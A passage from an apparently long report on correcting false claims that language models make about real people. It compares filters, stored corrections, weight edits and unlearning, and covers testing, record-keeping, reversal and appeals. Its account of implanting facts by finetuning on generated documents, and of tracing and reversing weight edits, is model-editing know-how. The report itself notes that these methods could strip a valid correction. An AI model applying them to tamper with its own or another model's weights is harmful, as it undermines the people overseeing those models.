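4. Send entries back to a reviewer if the facts may have changed since the last check.
5. Repeat any weight edits or unlearning that the company still needs, and test the whole list once more.

The first step shows which errors have disappeared on their own. The company should still keep its entries for those errors, because they can come back in a later version or after a web search.

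Testing this much is feasible. With 95,000 corrections, 20 questions per correction and 10 answers per question, the model must produce 19 million answers. At a fifth of a second per answer, roughly LightEdit's speed with a small model, one machine would need 44 days and a thousand machines about an hour. Longer answers from a larger model would take more computing power, but a company that can train such a model can afford it. People would still have to review the failures. If 2% of corrections fail, they would have 1,900 records to rewrite before the release.

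Engineers can also use the list to improve the next round of training. They can leave out pages that reviewers found to be fabricated, or add a correction beside an outdated report. They should not delete every page that mentions a name on the list, since that would remove the violinist's concert reviews along with the false accusation.

Awkwardly, the company therefore has to keep information about people who asked it to say less about them. Without some record of Holmen's complaint, it could not check whether the next model calls him a murderer. It should limit who can read the list and keep identity documents out of it.

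### How the costs grow

A name filter is easy to extend, since a computer can check text against thousands of names very quickly, but it harms the people it blocks by mistake. If each name on the list would otherwise appear in one answer per million, a filter with 100 names would block one answer in 10,000, while one with 95,000 names would block about 9% of all answers.

Problems with stored corrections grow more slowly as corrections accumulate. In WikiBigEdit, retrieval at most doubled the time a model took to answer, even with more than half a million stored facts. Much of the added time comes from the longer prompt, whose length does not increase as more facts are stored. The software becomes more likely to apply a correction to the wrong question as similar records accumulate, so it should search by name first and compare only the records for that name. A company should also test the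 search on its own users' questions. In tests by Jung and colleagues, RECIPE, another system that retrieves stored facts, gave the new answer to 92% of questions on ZSRE but only 57% on RIPE.

Weight edits are easy to calculate but take a lot of work to check, because each new edit can damage earlier ones. If engineers make 1,000 edits one at a time and test every edit made so far after each one, they need 500,500 checks. Making the edits in ten batches of 100 and testing after each batch reduces this to 5,500.

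Synthetic document finetuning costs more per correction. At $20 for the 10,000 documents used in each correction, 95,000 corrections would cost $1.9 million and produce about 475 billion tokens, equal to roughly 3% of the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3. A large developer could pay for that. It is less clear whether so many corrections would interfere with one another, since Slocum and colleagues implanted only one fact at a time.

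Unlearning needs a training run too. One run can cover a batch of requests, but the company still has to build a forget set for each one.

| Method | Main cost of one more correction | What gets worse as the list grows | Work for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Almost nothing | More namesakes blocked | Reconnect the filter |
| Stored correction | Writing and checking a record | More similar records to confuse | Retest, and rewrite some records |
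| Weight edit | Calculation or generated documents, then retesting | Earlier edits and other abilities fade | Make every edit again |
| Unlearning | A forget set and a share of a training run | Other abilities decline | Repeat it if the claim returns |

Stored corrections take the fewest resources when there are many corrections to handle, and they don't block answers about other people with the same name. A developer that releases its model's weights still has to choose which corrections to train into the model. It should start with serious, clearly disproved accusations that the model makes often, and train them all in one run. That run should come as late as possible before release, because later training may undo some of the corrections.

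## Testing, recording and reversing a correction

Before a company changes what a model says about a person, it has to measure the model's answers and save whatever it is about to alter. It can then check whether the change worked, and undo it if the requester lied.

### What a model asserts when its answers vary

A single answer is weak evidence of what a model asserts. Reisizadeh and colleagues used NPO to train a small Llama model to forget some of TOFU's invented authors. On average, 20.6% of single answers still revealed facts the model was meant to forget. With 128 answers to each question, the average chance that at least one would reveal them was 74.5%.

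But a model retrained without those authors reached 16.9% and 62.2%, so a company needs a baseline. It could ask the model the same questions about invented women with names like Jane Roe's. If the answers link those women to embezzlement just as often, the answers about Roe are probably guesses too.

An average failure rate can also hide large differences between questions. If every question had carried a 20.6% risk of revealing the fact, 128 answers would almost certainly have included one that revealed it. Some questions must have brought out the fact often and others hardly ever, so the company should count failures separately for each kind of question.

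It should also test with the same settings its users get. When the researchers let the model choose only among its few most probable tokens, extra answers revealed almost nothing more, but the same model leaked much more when it could choose from more tokens.

A second model that judges meaning grades answers better than a score based on shared words. Such scores often rated false answers highly. A false answer can share most of its words with the correct one, as "Jane Roe was convicted" does with "Jane Roe was never convicted". The second model should read the whole answer, since Yang and colleagues found that edited models often add errors after a correct start.

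### Scoring a claim against alternatives

A company with access to the model's probabilities can also measure how strongly the model links a claim to a name, without waiting for the claim to appear in an answer. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a data set for this purpose called WikiMem. It has more than 5,000 sentence templates covering 243 kinds of fact about people from Wikidata, such as occupation, spouse and criminal convictions.

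The method puts the true value and 100 alternatives into the same sentence, for example "Jane Roe's profession is accountant" and "Jane Roe's profession is carpenter". For each sentence it computes *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a lower *L* means a likelier sentence. The score of value *v* for person *h* is

[*L*(*h*₀, *v*) − *L*(*h*, *v*)] − *α* × average of [*L*(*h*₀, *v*) − *L*(*h′*, *v*)]

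Here *h*₀ is a generic subject, "this person", and *h′* stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Roe". Staufer sets *α* to 1, so the generic subject cancels out. The score is then the average *L* for the scrambled names minus *L* for the real name.

Suppose "fraud" has an *L* of 8 after Jane Roe's name and 8.5 after the scrambled names, while "embezzlement" has 9 and 12. Fraud is likelier than embezzlement after her name, but it is also likelier after the scrambled names. Embezzlement scores 3 (12 − 9) and fraud scores only 0.5, so embezzlement is the offence the model has linked to her name.

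Staufer tested 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters on 200 people, half of them well known, and on five kinds of fact. The main measure was how consistently the true value came first across 11 wordings. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When a single successful wording counted as a success, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. This looser count is the better one for checking whether a false claim can ever come out.

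A company could place "embezzlement" among 100 other offences and compare its rank before and after a weight edit. But this ranking score cannot show which Jane Roe the model associates with the offence. Adding details such as her city might help, but in Staufer's tests extra facts lowered every model's scores, so the company should compare only scores from identical wordings. A low score also does not guarantee that the claim will never appear in a long answer.

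Outsiders usually cannot see these probabilities, so *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents a browser tool that tests a chatbot through its answers. The tool gives the chatbot a sentence whose last word is cut to its first two letters, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and asks it to complete the word. It repeats this with other wordings and random wrong letters, then reports which answers recur.

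*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o with 303 EU residents. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 kinds of fact, including hair colour and native language. It probably inferred some of these facts from names, since accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28.4% for the rest. Models also gave confident answers about people who did not exist. The tool can show a requester what a model tends to produce, but not where that output came from.

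### A test set for Jane Roe

To find out what users will see, the company has to ask ordinary questions and read the answers. This set would suit the accountant:

| Kind of test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Has the Leeds accountant Jane Roe ever been convicted?" | No known conviction |
| Name only | "Who is Jane Roe?" | Keeps the women apart or asks which one |
| Indirect | "Should I let Jane Roe of Harris & Co handle my savings?" | No mention of a conviction as hers |
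| Reversed | "Which Leeds accountants have stolen from clients?" | Does not name her |
| Negated | "Is it true that the accountant Jane Roe has no conviction?" | Agrees with the direct answer |
| Push-back | The user insists for four turns that a newspaper reported her conviction | Explains the mix-up and holds to it |
| Other language | The direct question in Polish | Same answer as in English |
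| Namesake | "What happened to the Jane Roe tried for embezzlement in 2019?" | A court convicted her |
| Bystander | "Where does the violinist Jane Roe play?" | No mention of embezzlement |
| Unrelated | "What does Harris & Co do?" | Same as before the correction |

The company should run every test in many wordings, with web search on and off. It should add one conversation in which the user provides real new evidence, such as a judgment from last month and the name of the court that issued it, to check that the model updates its answer when it should.

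### How many answers are enough

Suppose the model repeats the accusation in a share *q* of its answers. The chance of seeing no repeats in *n* independent answers is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Clean answers | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
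| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So 300 clean answers support the claim that the rate is below about 1%, but they do not show that it is zero. For an accusation of murder, the company should collect 3,000. Each answer has to come from a new conversation, and the software must not reuse an earlier reply. If the 300 answers cover 30 wordings, the 1% limit applies to the average across those wordings, not to each one.

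A reasonable pass rule requires 300 clean answers for each of the first seven kinds of test with search on, and another 300 for each with search off, for a total of 4,200. For the other three kinds, the share of correct answers should fall by no more than five percentage points.

This rule is so strict that a correction that fails only once in 10,000 answers would still have about a one-in-three chance of failing somewhere among the 4,200. The company could instead allow one failure in a group if it then extends that group to 473 answers and finds no other failure. The same correction would then fail the test only about 1% of the time, but a group with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

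The company should run the same tests before the correction. If the model accused the accountant in 2 of 300 answers beforehand, another 300 answers would contain no accusations about 13% of the time even if the correction changed nothing. Journalists could not reproduce the murder story about Holmen, so comparing the two sets of results may show no difference in his case. The company can then only estimate an upper limit on how often the model still produces the story.

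### What the record must hold

Suppose the convicted Jane Roe got a correction in March with a forged court order, and a journalist exposes the forgery in November. The company needs to find the change, undo it and check who else used the same trick. Besides the wording and test questions that it already keeps for future models, its record should therefore contain:

- the evidence, where each document came from and how the reviewer checked it
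- the reviewer's name and reasons, and anyone who approved the decision
- the exact change, with its date and every product and model version it affected
- the test settings and results from before and after
- a date for the next review, or an expiry date if the change is temporary

An investigator can use these details to search for other requests that relied on the same law firm, website or court stamp. The reviewer's name helps investigators find careless or corrupt decisions, but if a company uses it mainly to punish mistakes, reviewers will learn to refuse difficult requests.

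The company should rarely delete a correction automatically when it expires, because the false accusation could then return without anyone noticing. Automatic deletion suits an emergency filter or the temporary suppression of a claim while the company investigates it. For the accountant's correction, the expiry date should only prompt someone to recheck the facts.

### Undoing each kind of change

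| Change | How to undo it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name filter | Delete the name from the list | None |
| Stored correction | Withdraw the record or restore an earlier version | Other products may hold copies |
| Weight edit | Restore saved weights or subtract the edit | Later changes may depend on it |
| Document training | Remove the added weights, if engineers kept them separate | After merging, the company needs an older copy |
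| Unlearning | Return to an older copy and repeat the other removals | Expensive, and honest requests need new tests |

A ROME edit is easy to save because it consists of one column and one row of numbers. Subtracting their product restores the old weights exactly if nothing else has changed. But ROME calculates each edit from the current weights, so removing an earlier edit may stop a later edit to a similar name from giving the intended answer.

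Without a saved copy, engineers can sometimes remove an edit by examining the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple matrices ordered by strength:

*W′* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *σ* is a strength, and each *u* and *v* is a vector. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to appear in the first few terms. The researchers deleted up to 15 of these terms and checked whether the edited model's next token then matched the original model's. At best, this reversed 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B.

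Other edits were harder to reverse. At best, the researchers reversed 75% of single MEMIT edits in Mistral 7B and 55% in Qwen2.5. When 1,000 MEMIT edits were made together, they reversed at most 67% and 47%. AlphaEdit spreads its changes more thinly, so they had to delete 2,162 terms from each edited matrix in Llama 3 to reverse 64% of edits.

Youssef and colleagues also trained models to work out an edit's new answer from the changed weights alone. The models recovered the answer for 91% to 99% of ROME edits on familiar kinds of fact, but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes an earlier way to detect edited facts from a model's internal vectors and output probabilities, but an investigator needs a list of facts to check.

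Deleting the strongest terms removes honest corrections along with the fraudulent one. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by shrinking only the entries in those terms that affect the chosen facts. They made 100 edits and reversed 50. In Llama 3 8B edited with ROME, the model's next token matched the original model's for 76% of the reversed facts, up from 28%. It stayed the same for 84% of the other edits, compared with 31% when the terms were deleted completely.

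The figures for AlphaEdit were only 50% and 57%. Simply editing the chosen facts back did about as well as the new method on this set of facts, and preserved more of the other edits. Jiang and colleagues also assume that someone already knows which facts to reverse. A company with good records knows this, but it should also have the original weights. These methods are more useful to someone who has downloaded a model that others have edited, but that person could also use them to remove the accountant's correction.

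### Public disclosure

The Lumen archive has let outsiders catch fraudulent removal requests that search companies missed. An archive of correction requests could do the same, but it would also publish the accusations. Anyone who read Holmen's entry would learn that a man had asked a company to stop calling him a murderer. Leaving out his name would not protect him much if the entry mentioned Trondheim and two boys.

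Search companies' transparency reports avoid this by publishing totals. According to Staufer, nearly half of Google's delisting requests fell into categories with approval rates of 3.4% to 34.4%, such as professional information and wrongdoing. Approval rates were 48.2% to 96.8% in more sensitive categories, such as home addresses and sexual orientation. Similar figures would reveal whether an AI company approved nearly all requests about wrongdoing, but not whether it approved one embezzler's request based on a forged order.

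The best compromise is for the company to publish totals and give a few outside researchers confidential access to a random sample of full records. The totals should cover the type of claim, the kind of evidence, the decision, the method and the number of later reversals. The company should merge very small categories, because an entry such as "one surgeon in Malta" identifies a person. The researchers could look for repeated wording and recheck court documents.

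Users also deserve some warning that answers may be incomplete. If the warning appears only on answers about people who have had something removed, it will make them look guilty. A general notice on all answers about private individuals avoids this, though most readers will soon ignore it.

### Appeals and objections

Under the GDPR, a company that refuses a request has to give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. An internal appeal is usually quicker than either. A different reviewer should handle the appeal and look at the evidence before reading the first decision. If the dispute is about what the chatbot says, saved answers from several days, with the model version and search setting, are better evidence than one screenshot. Many people cannot collect such evidence, so the company should also run its own tests.

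People harmed by a wrongly granted request have a harder time challenging it because they may never learn of it. Telling the publisher of the original report would help, as long as the notice does not reveal more about the requester than the report did. The company should also let anyone submit evidence that an answer leaves out an important fact, whether or not a correction exists.

Objectors can lie too. A violent former partner might claim that a chatbot has wrongly removed a woman's address to find out whether she asked for that. The precaution of identical replies should therefore also cover objectors. A journalist who objects may find this frustrating, but can later check the chatbot's answer.

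Before restoring a claim, the company should let the original requester respond, unless this would endanger someone. With the harms assumed earlier, it should restore a claim only if the claim is more than about 71% likely to be true. A matching court record would easily meet that standard, but a new website repeating the accusation would not. If the hidden claim is that a surgeon injures patients, the threshold falls to 25%, and the chatbot should mention the allegation and its source while the review continues.
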